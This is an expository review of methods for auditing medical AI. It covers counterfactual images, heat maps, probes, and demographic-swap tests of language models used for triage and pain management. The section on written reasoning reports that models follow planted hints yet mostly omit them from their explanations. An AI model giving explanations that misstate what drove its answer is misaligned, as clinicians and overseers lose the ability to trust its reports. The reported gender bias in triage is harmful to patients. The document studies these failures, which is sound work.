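DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network learned from the two sets of images without using the classifier, so its edits show how the data sets differ. It altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, along with markers and image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so they respond to the combined edits, but the test does not show how much of that response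 came from the changes to the lungs.

The study also shows a weakness in external validation. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to the disease in both places, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass external validation. Good performance on outside patients is therefore evidence that a model works at other hospitals, but only indirect evidence that it bases its answers on the lungs.

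Researchers can also screen data sets for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors, which are networks each trained to pick up one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, the data set contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method requires the images but no access to the diagnostic model, and it can find only shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

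### Generated images of skin

A marker is easy to swap because it sits in one place. The features that matter in a photograph of a mole, such as its colours or the texture of the surrounding skin, overlap and spread across the picture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used a generative network to make the counterfactual images. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two publicly available smartphone apps.

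For each classifier, the team trained a generator to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Training rewarded the generator for images that looked real, received the intended score, and could be converted back into the original photograph. The training algorithm needed the classifier's gradients to move the images toward the intended score, so the method required white-box access, even though the finished images are ordinary inputs that anybody could submit.

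The team got the two apps' weights by extracting them from the Android installation files. The developers of another classifier, ModelDerm, declined to share the weights of their latest version because of commercial plans, so the team audited a version from 2018. Developers of other well-known systems also refused, so the audit did not include those systems.

Two dermatologists then looked at pairs of images without knowing which version the classifier had classified as malignant. They said which one looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed. The pairs came from 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. Each image had one pair for each of the five classifiers.

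The most frequent difference was the darkness of the lesion. Four of the classifiers generally treated a darker lesion as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. ModelDerm did the opposite on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. But the dermatologists also recorded differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots and a pink tint, and these shifted the classifiers' outputs in different directions. For one classifier, they noted a change in pinkness in 42% of the dermatoscope pairs.

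The team checked the pink tint by using a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images without changing anything else. DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model, scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant. Both results matched what the generated images had suggested. The colour test needs only a model's outputs, so someone with nothing but the app could have run it, although the idea of testing colour came from the generator's images.

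Other findings are harder to interpret. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, but the generator cannot separate a darker skin tone from dimmer lighting. DeGrave and colleagues find both possibilities worrying, but a developer might need more patients with dark skin to address the first and better control of image exposure to address the second.

The images also don't explain how a dependence arose. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author, suggested that hair had an influence because the training images may have included many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. Confirming that would require checking the training set.

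Generated images keep getting more convincing. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual retinal images from real ones. The generator in that study also used guidance from the classifier. Realistic images avoid the problem of the strange grey square, but even a perfectly realistic image can differ from the original in several ways at once.

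### Changing the patient in a prompt

Text is easier to edit cleanly than an image, because a tester can replace "male" with "female" in a case description and leave every other word alone. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models this way, using cases built from real emergency visits at a Boston hospital. Each model had to assign an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The team made a second version of 9,346 cases with the patient's gender changed and a first name to match, and collected 374,275 answers. They worked entirely through online services and used only the models' replies.

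With the ordinary prompt, the models gave the two versions different urgency levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. These figures alone don't measure gender bias, so the table compares them with a condition in which the team removed name, age and gender from both versions. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the model rated the woman less urgent, divided by the number in which it rated the man less urgent.

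| Model | Pairs that differ, full details | Pairs that differ, details removed | Ratio, full details | Ratio, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |

Once those details are gone, the two versions should be practically the same text. Nemotron still gave different answers in most of these cases, so its 43.8% looks largely like instability. Gemini's rate, by contrast, fell almost to the 0.4% that the team measured by running 500 unchanged cases twice, so nearly all of its differences came from the name and gender.

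With full details, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in roughly 765 pairs and the man as less urgent in roughly 355. Without the details, the imbalance disappeared. Random variation should affect men and women equally, so the direction of the differences is good evidence that DeepSeek relied on gender. Merely counting the differences would have missed this, because its answers differed equally often with and without the details. Telling the model to ignore demographics hardly helped, as the ratio of women to men rated less urgent only fell to 2.12.

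Young and Matthews also changed the gender while keeping the original name. DeepSeek still disadvantaged women, with a ratio of 1.57, while Gemini's ratio was 1.00. The two models had shown the same kind of bias in the main test, but the bias depended on different parts of the prompt. When the team removed name and gender but kept age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, which they attribute to age. However, both versions of a case give the same age, so age alone cannot explain a difference between them. The cause might be chance or leftover gendered words.

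The same caution applies to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which adding a demographic phrase before a medical question changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). The paper describes this as a stress test with deliberately artificial phrases and warns against reading its figures as real-world rates. Interpreting them also requires knowing how often each model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

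In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models and found no bias in their main comparisons that survived statistical correction. They gave each case eight identities, combining four races with two sexes, and either stated the identity or implied it with a name. They matched the random seed so that each comparison started from the same random choices. In the larger of the study's two parts, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point on a scale of 0 to 10. Differences between models were far larger. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

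The two studies are compatible. They used different tasks and mostly different models, and they could detect effects of different sizes. DeepSeek's imbalance in the triage study amounts to about 4 cases in 100. The first part of the pain study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it could easily have missed an imbalance as small as DeepSeek's. Its severity ratings give much firmer evidence of equal treatment. Neither study covers what a nurse or doctor sees in person, and the results apply only to the exact models and prompts tested.

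### Is written reasoning evidence?

A language model can also generate an explanation of its answer, which a clinician may take as a record of how the model reached it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) stresses that a model can answer a clinical question correctly while citing concepts that don't govern its behaviour.

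An outside tester can check a model's explanation in two ways without seeing how the model reached its answer. If the explanation is faithful, removing a fact it presents as decisive should change the answer, and any fact that changes the answer should appear in the explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* uses the first check, deleting the cited text and recording whether the answer changes.

Afolabi and colleagues applied both to three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to support each with an exact quotation from the question. The team then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. If a model cites five facts and only one removal changes its answer, the score for that question is 1/5. The average score was about 0.10 for all three models, so removing a cited fact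 left the answer unchanged roughly nine times out of ten.

Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reasoning is often a justification added afterwards. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because exam questions contain overlapping clues. One of their questions describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited immune disorder. A doctor would probably reach the same diagnosis without the mention of silver hair, but could still honestly cite the hair when it was mentioned. This is the same problem as with the two 0.9s. The team acknowledges that removing one fact at a time gives only a lower limit on each fact's influence.

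They also found that wrong answers became right after removals at a higher rate than right answers became wrong, with a difference of 28 percentage points for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrong, so its correction rate is based on those eight.

The second check gave a much clearer result. The team added a hint to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The explanations therefore often left out the hint, even though it had clearly decided many of the answers. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones, though their own reading of a sample agreed with it. An assistant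 may reasonably follow an explicit hint, but it should not present the result as independent clinical reasoning.

Not every cue had this effect. When the example questions in the prompt always had B as the correct answer, the models showed hardly any preference for B afterwards.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) combines the two checks into one measure. For each fact in a question, it estimates how much changing the fact alters the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations imply that the fact mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so 1 means that explanations emphasise exactly the facts with the most influence. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.18 to 0.77. Claude scored −0.27 on one question, where the patient's mental status on arrival influenced its answers more than any other fact but was never mentioned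 in its explanations.

Written reasoning can suggest hypotheses to test. It may name a fact the model does use or reveal an error a clinician can spot. But these experiments give no reason to accept it as a record of how the model reached its answer, particularly when it leaves something out. Lay readers may also judge its quality poorly. In a small comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians saw clear differences between three models' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity.

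### Where a changed answer stops helping

All of these experiments depend on the tester choosing the right thing to change. Testers got the idea of changing the laterality markers from heat maps, and the pink tint from a generator with access to gradients. Occlusion and LIME search more widely, but only among the regions or features that the tester has defined. Even the dermatologists, who could write down anything they noticed, could report only differences that people can see and name. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns specific to the classifiers.

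A change in the output also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Suppose an edit removes a chest drain from an X-ray, changes nothing else, and the pneumothorax score drops from 0.88 to 0.35. The network may contain a detector for tubes. It may respond to any long, bright edge, so a pacemaker wire could also raise the score. Or it may have learned a broader pattern of treated patients that includes drains, stitches and monitoring leads. All three networks would respond to the edit in the same way. A tester can distinguish between some of these explanations with further edits, such as adding a wire to an X-ray without a drain, but only by thinking of inputs for which the explanations imply different scores. These edits also can't locate the part of the network responsible.

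## Do heat maps show what an image model used?

A heat map is an overlay meant to show which regions of an image influenced a model's output. In the COVID-19 study described in the previous section, the researchers got the idea of testing the laterality markers from heat maps. Whether a map is useful for the pneumothorax model depends on whether it changes with the model's weights, whether it marks the disease, and whether it can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. Researchers have tested these separately, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

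### How the software draws the map

The simplest heat map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. If z is the model's total for pneumothorax, before the conversion into a score between 0 and 1, the value at pixel i is

Eᵢ = |∂z/∂xᵢ|

A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if a pixel changed, not how much the pixel contributed to the output. In a toy model with two pixels, z = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the heat map shows the first pixel six times as bright as the second. The map is the same for every image because, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out, the gradients of a linear model are its weights. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 200, the first pixel adds nothing to z and the second adds 100, but the first is still brighter on the map.

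A gradient can also be zero for a feature the model relies on. Imagine that a model counts evidence of a drain only up to a limit, min(d, 1), and that an X-ray has d = 2. A slight change in d makes no difference, so the gradient is 0. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

Eᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

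The drain's gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the drain's full contribution. Guided backpropagation, another variant, discards negative values while working backward through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, starts from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces many small grids of activations, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the Z cells of each grid Aᵏ to get a multiplier, then adds up the multiplied grids and sets negative totals to zero:

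αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In an example with two grids of four cells each, the gradients for the first grid are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so α₁ = 0.5. The gradients for the second grid average −0.2, so α₂ = −0.2.

| Cell | A¹ | A² | 0.5A¹ − 0.2A² | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
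| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The software stretches this grid over the X-ray, and the viewer sees a glow on the right. The pattern on the left lowered the score, but the final step removes it from the heat map.

Grad-CAM requires activations and gradients, so nobody can compute it from outputs alone. An outsider with very precise scores could estimate the pixel gradients by changing one pixel at a time, but a 224-by-224 image would take 50,176 extra runs. Someone with inside access can compute those gradients with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A company could run the calculation itself and release only the finished maps.

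### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input. They redrew the heat maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes cannot show what the trained network learned.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, and the team counts both methods as passing. On one similarity measure, though, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture however many layers were random. Its pictures also resembled those of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

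Integrated gradients fell in between. The pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as randomization began, but a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The image stays visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. On an X-ray, the black area outside the body would stay blank whatever the model's weights were.

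The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work disputes the finding against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the correct object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to the weights, which agrees with the original result for plain gradients. A method whose maps really are independent of the model still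 can't show what the model used. Passing the test doesn't show much either, since a method that displayed the weights as meaningless speckle would also pass.

### Does the map mark the disease?

To test this, researchers compare heat maps with outlines or boxes that people have drawn. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with everyday photographs. They kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared that box with the one around the real object. For the network's top guess, the error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps. These rates include the 30.4% of photographs in which the network named the wrong object.

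A pneumothorax is harder for a heat map to outline than a dog because it can be narrower than one cell of the map's grid. One common measure of overlap is the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. In some networks, Grad-CAM's grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 X-ray. If the rim of air beside the lung is 5 pixels wide and lies within one column of cells, a map that marks exactly the right cells has an overlap of only 5/16, or about 0.31. A radiologist tracing the rim by hand could achieve a much higher overlap.

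Overlap can also be poor because the map accurately shows a flaw in the model. If the network uses the drain, an accurate map should mark the drain, and it will then score badly at locating the disease. Good overlap is just as hard to interpret, because doctors place the drain in the same pocket of air, and a single Grad-CAM cell can contain both the lung edge and the drain. A hospital can use comparison with a radiologist's outline to judge whether the map is useful for finding a pneumothorax, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about what the model relies on.

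Comparing heat maps with occlusion, the covering method from the previous section, is a more direct test of what the model relied on. Across 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM maps and the effect of covering each patch, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method, which seems fair, but 0.254 is low. Some of the disagreement may come from faults in occlusion itself.

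### Planted shortcuts

A heat map of an ordinary X-ray can't be checked, because nobody knows for certain what the model used. Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut in the training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, from which the model had to estimate bone age, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background.

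To check that the model had learned to use the tag, the team then added it to images that the model had put in another class. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the tagged class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the planted signals. This check needs only the model's outputs, so it is a black-box test, and the team used its results as the right answer when judging the white-box maps.

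The table gives the results for hand X-rays and the tag. The numbers measure visual similarity, and the team reads 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The ideal map marks only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
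| Normal model on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model with normal model, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the model used it, but they also marked it, only somewhat less clearly, when the model ignored it. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted could not have been sure that the model was using it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew what to look for.

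The last row represents an inspector who has never thought of the tag and looks only at images without one. The paper concludes that the maps would not have alerted this inspector. The figures support this less well than the paper suggests, because on the team's own scale three of the four methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two models. The inspector's real difficulty is having no normal version of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this work, found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's shortcuts, but in a form that people often cannot perceive.

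Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The spurious model's median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the team had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among warned participants who used a method that tests for named concepts, which the next section covers.

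Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a similar experiment on chest X-rays, with models that detect an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanting edge to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. They scored each heat-map method by how much of the added feature fell within the top 10% of highlighted pixels, using only images where adding the feature reversed the model's answer.

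Gradient-based maps did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model used the planted feature. Among methods that work on any trained network, SHAP did best, although it did less well on the thin lines. SHAP's general form needs only the model's outputs, so here a black-box method beat two that use the model's internals. Attri-Net, a network built to produce its own maps as a step in its calculation, had the best overall balance and was the only one to highlight the lines in a way a person could understand.

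### Comparing maps across models

These experiments are several years old, and they mostly judge maps one image at a time. Newer methods add the missing comparison model and compare maps statistically over a whole test set. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses three models: the model under audit, a reference model trained on the same task with data balanced by an attribute such as patient sex, and a model trained to predict that attribute.

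Their software divides every heat map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's ranks with a straight-line fit and keeps the errors, e_audit. It does the same for the sex predictor to get e_sex. The final measure is a partial correlation:

ρ = corr(e_audit, e_sex)

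Suppose the fit predicts that a region near the breast shadow will rank 60th for both models, but it ranks 10th for the audited model and 20th for the sex predictor. The errors are −50 and −40. Both models depart from the reference in the same direction, which raises ρ. A high ρ suggests that the audited model uses regions that reveal a patient's sex, even if no radiologist can see the cue.

The team tested this on models that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). In the most biased training set, 9,950 of the 10,000 X-rays showed either women with effusion or men without it. The partial correlation was at least 0.90 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the team added more counterexamples to the training data.

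This is good evidence that the measure responds to the strength of a shortcut, but the evidence that it finds the right regions is weaker. When the team weakened the network's internal signals from the suspect regions and strengthened those from regions linked to the disease, accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 26% to 30% for one network design and fell from 35% to 33% for the other. The significance test also shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar values because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the image. This can make a correlation look more certain than it is.

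An average over the whole test set can also hide a shortcut that affects only some patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the comparison for each image and sorts the results into eight recurring patterns. On chest X-rays, the patterns linked to sex concentrated around the breast shadow or low in the image outside the lungs, while those linked to effusion highlighted the lungs.

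They then covered 12.5% of each X-ray and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst of four groups (men and women, with and without effusion). Before covering, the gap was 41 percentage points for ResNet, a convolutional network, and 37 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The table shows the change in this gap, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

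| Model and source of the map | Sex-linked regions covered | Effusion-linked regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, recurring pattern | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| ResNet, single image | −11.8 | +6.2 | −2.1 |
| Transformer, recurring pattern | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Transformer, single image | +3.2 | +18.3 | +20.1 |

The most important comparison is with the random column. For ResNet, covering the regions from the recurring patterns narrowed the gap by almost the same amount as covering random ones, so we can learn little about the map from that result. The single-image map did better, but the random results varied by about 8 points between trained copies of the model. For the transformer, covering sex-linked regions did far less damage than covering random ones. Achara and colleagues caution against treating the maps as causal evidence, partly because a region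 can raise the correlation when both models rank it unexpectedly low.

Both methods require someone to name a suspect attribute, such as sex, and have labels for it. They can locate an unseen cue to that attribute, but they can't identify an attribute nobody suspected, such as the presence of a chest drain. An older method, spectral relevance analysis, comes closer to doing so by clustering heat maps so that a person can look for odd groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that it performed poorly with complex features and with data in which very few images lacked the shortcut, which is when a hospital would need it most.

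### Where, but not why

Critics object that even a perfect heat map shows only a location. A highlight over the upper chest could mean that the network detected the drain, the lung edge or a monitoring lead, and the map doesn't show which, or whether the network read the feature correctly. Some maps barely change with the answer they are meant to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". A viewer who expects the model to use the lungs may take a highlight there as confirmation. Rudin argues that this kind of gap between an explanation and the model's actual calculation is a reason to use readable models in medicine instead.

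Defenders of heat maps can point to errors the maps helped people find. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which gave the team a reason to count the men and women in the training images. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, an imbalance that counting would have revealed even without the maps. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

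Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heat maps to confirm a specific suspicion about a visible feature, on images that contain the feature and for the class it predicts. This is a more modest use than explaining a diagnosis, and it fits the planted-shortcut results. To check whether a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, a tester would draw maps for the pneumothorax score on X-rays with drains. The tester would also draw them for a model known to ignore drains, to see how often the maps wrongly suggest that a model uses them. Editing the drains out of the same X-rays would then show whether the score depends on them.

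## Can a model's internal information be read, and does the model use it?

Heat maps don't establish what a network found in an X-ray, so testers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The last layer of an imaging network often has about a thousand activations for each X-ray, none labeled "drain" or "female", for example. A tester who can record the activations can try to recover such facts from them, but needs a different experiment to test whether the facts affect the score.

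### How a probe works

The usual tool for recovering a fact is a probe. To probe a pneumothorax network for patient sex, the tester first freezes the network so that its weights can't change. The tester then runs several thousand X-rays through it, from patients whose sex is on record, and saves the activations h from one layer. On these numbers the tester trains the probe, which is a simple formula:

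p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

p is the predicted probability that the patient is female, b is a learned constant, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own learned weight. Finally, the tester measures the probe's AUC on patients outside its training data. The further this AUC is above 0.5, the better the layer encodes sex.

Testers keep probes this simple because a large network trained on the activations might do a lot of the calculation itself. Its success would then reveal little about the form in which the model being tested holds the information.

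Comparison networks also help in interpreting a probe's results. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, probed disease networks for race and sex, and ran the same probes on a network with random weights and on one trained only on everyday photographs. If a probe does nearly as well on those two networks, the information was easy to extract from the image, and its presence in a disease network has little to do with what that network learned about disease.

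### Encoded but not used

A successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe recovered. Suppose a network's last layer has two activations, and h₁ − h₂ is positive whenever an X-ray shows a chest drain. Network A calculates its pneumothorax score as h₁ + h₂. Network B has the same activations but calculates 2h₁. A probe that reads h₁ − h₂ gives the same result for both networks, but if h₁ − h₂ changes while h₁ + h₂ stays fixed, only B's score changes.

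| X-ray | h₁ | h₂ | Probe for drain (h₁ − h₂) | Total in A (h₁ + h₂) | Total in B (2h₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Without drain | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The probe identifies the drain perfectly in both networks. The drain doesn't change the total in A but adds 4 to it in B. The probe can't distinguish the networks because its only input is the activations, and the networks differ in the step after the activations.

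Glocker and colleagues compare a probe on a model's last layer to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe can't detect patients' sex, the model's disease score doesn't differ consistently between men and women, because a score that did would itself work as a probe for sex. A successful probe shows only that the model could be using the information.

### Race in chest X-ray models

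The distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses matters most in research on race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. Expert radiologists can't do this, and nobody had identified the features that made it possible. The team also froze networks trained to detect disease and replaced the last layer with one trained to predict race. The new layer could predict race even when race and disease were only weakly related in the data. They concluded that disease models were at risk of using race in their decisions.

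Other studies also found that models encode such facts. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recovered age, race and sex from the last layers of models for X-rays, eye disease and skin images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a probe on 480 chest X-rays recovered demographic information better than three radiologists with over ten years' experience.

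A probe for race may also be detecting something that is only correlated with race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied models that predict demographics from heart ultrasound videos. At other institutions, the models predicted age and sex well but race poorly. Their race predictions seemed to come from known differences between the patient groups rather than from race itself.

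Glocker and colleagues studied the question Gichoya's team had left open, using the same patients and the same split between training and test data. The CheXpert dataset had 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients, and MIMIC-CXR had 183,207 from 43,209. More than three quarters of the X-rays in each dataset came from White patients. The networks detected 14 conditions, and the team focused on two labels, "no finding" (a clear X-ray) and pleural effusion.

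The researchers set each model's threshold so that 20% of all patients without the label would receive it by mistake. For "no finding", this mistake means that the model calls an abnormal X-ray clear, so doctors might miss more disease in a group with a higher rate. The rate for Black patients was 23% in one collection and 25% in the other.

The model may be treating patients differently by race, but the Black patients in these collections were also younger on average and had different rates of disease, and either difference could shift the error rates. The team therefore drew new test sets from the old ones, with equal numbers from each racial group and with age and disease rates matched.

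| Error rate for Black patients (target 20%) | Original test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding" | 23% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | 25% | 21% |
| CheXpert, effusion | 16% | 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | 15% | 16% |

The difference almost disappeared for "no finding", but much of it remained for effusion. On the matched CheXpert set, the model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

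Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other collection. The error rate for "no finding" in Black patients was 23% when tested on CheXpert and 25% when tested on MIMIC-CXR, regardless of which collection the model was trained on. They take this as a sign that the differences come more from the make-up of the test sets than from bias in the models. That is plausible, but both models could also have learned the same bias, since the two collections have such similar racial imbalances.

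All of these measurements used only outputs and patient records. To look inside, the team trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, and compared its activations with those of a network trained on disease alone. They also plotted the main ways in which activations vary between patients, to see whether patients separated by race along the same lines as by disease. If they do, a model can hardly use one without the other. The team concluded mainly that a probe alone can't show whether a model uses the information, and that it needs to be combined with matched test sets and inspection of the activations.

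### Removing the information

A more direct test is to take the information out of the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They took six general-purpose networks trained by other groups, left them unchanged, and fitted simple classifiers on top for ten findings. They repeated the experiment for 24 patient attributes, including age, sex, race and 20 illnesses from hospital records.

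For each attribute, the team first worked out which part of the activations a straight-line formula could predict from it, written ĥ(a), and subtracted that part:

h̃ = h − ĥ(a)

For sex, this means subtracting the average difference between women's and men's activations. They then trained a new classifier on h̃ and measured how much the AUC fell.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC for findings |
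|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Of these three attributes, the one that probes recovered least well had by far the largest effect. This makes medical sense because heart failure causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, which were both among the findings. Across all the attributes, the strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in the patients' records best predicted the size of the fall, explaining about half of the variation. The strength of encoding added almost nothing to the prediction.

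Removing race also did not noticeably improve fairness. For each finding, Kim and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among racial groups. The average gap was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. The groups' average AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767, so part of this gap probably reflects chance variation in the smaller groups.

The team trained a new classifier after each removal, so the new one could make up for the missing race signal with anything correlated with it. A small fall in performance therefore shows that the classifier could do without the information, but the original classifier may still have been using it.

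The subtraction also removes only what a straight-line formula can capture. A larger probe could still recover sex and race from the altered activations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. To check whether this mattered, Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five attributes with a method that also captures curved relationships. Removing sex or race still had the smallest effects, about a fifth of the effect of removing heart failure.

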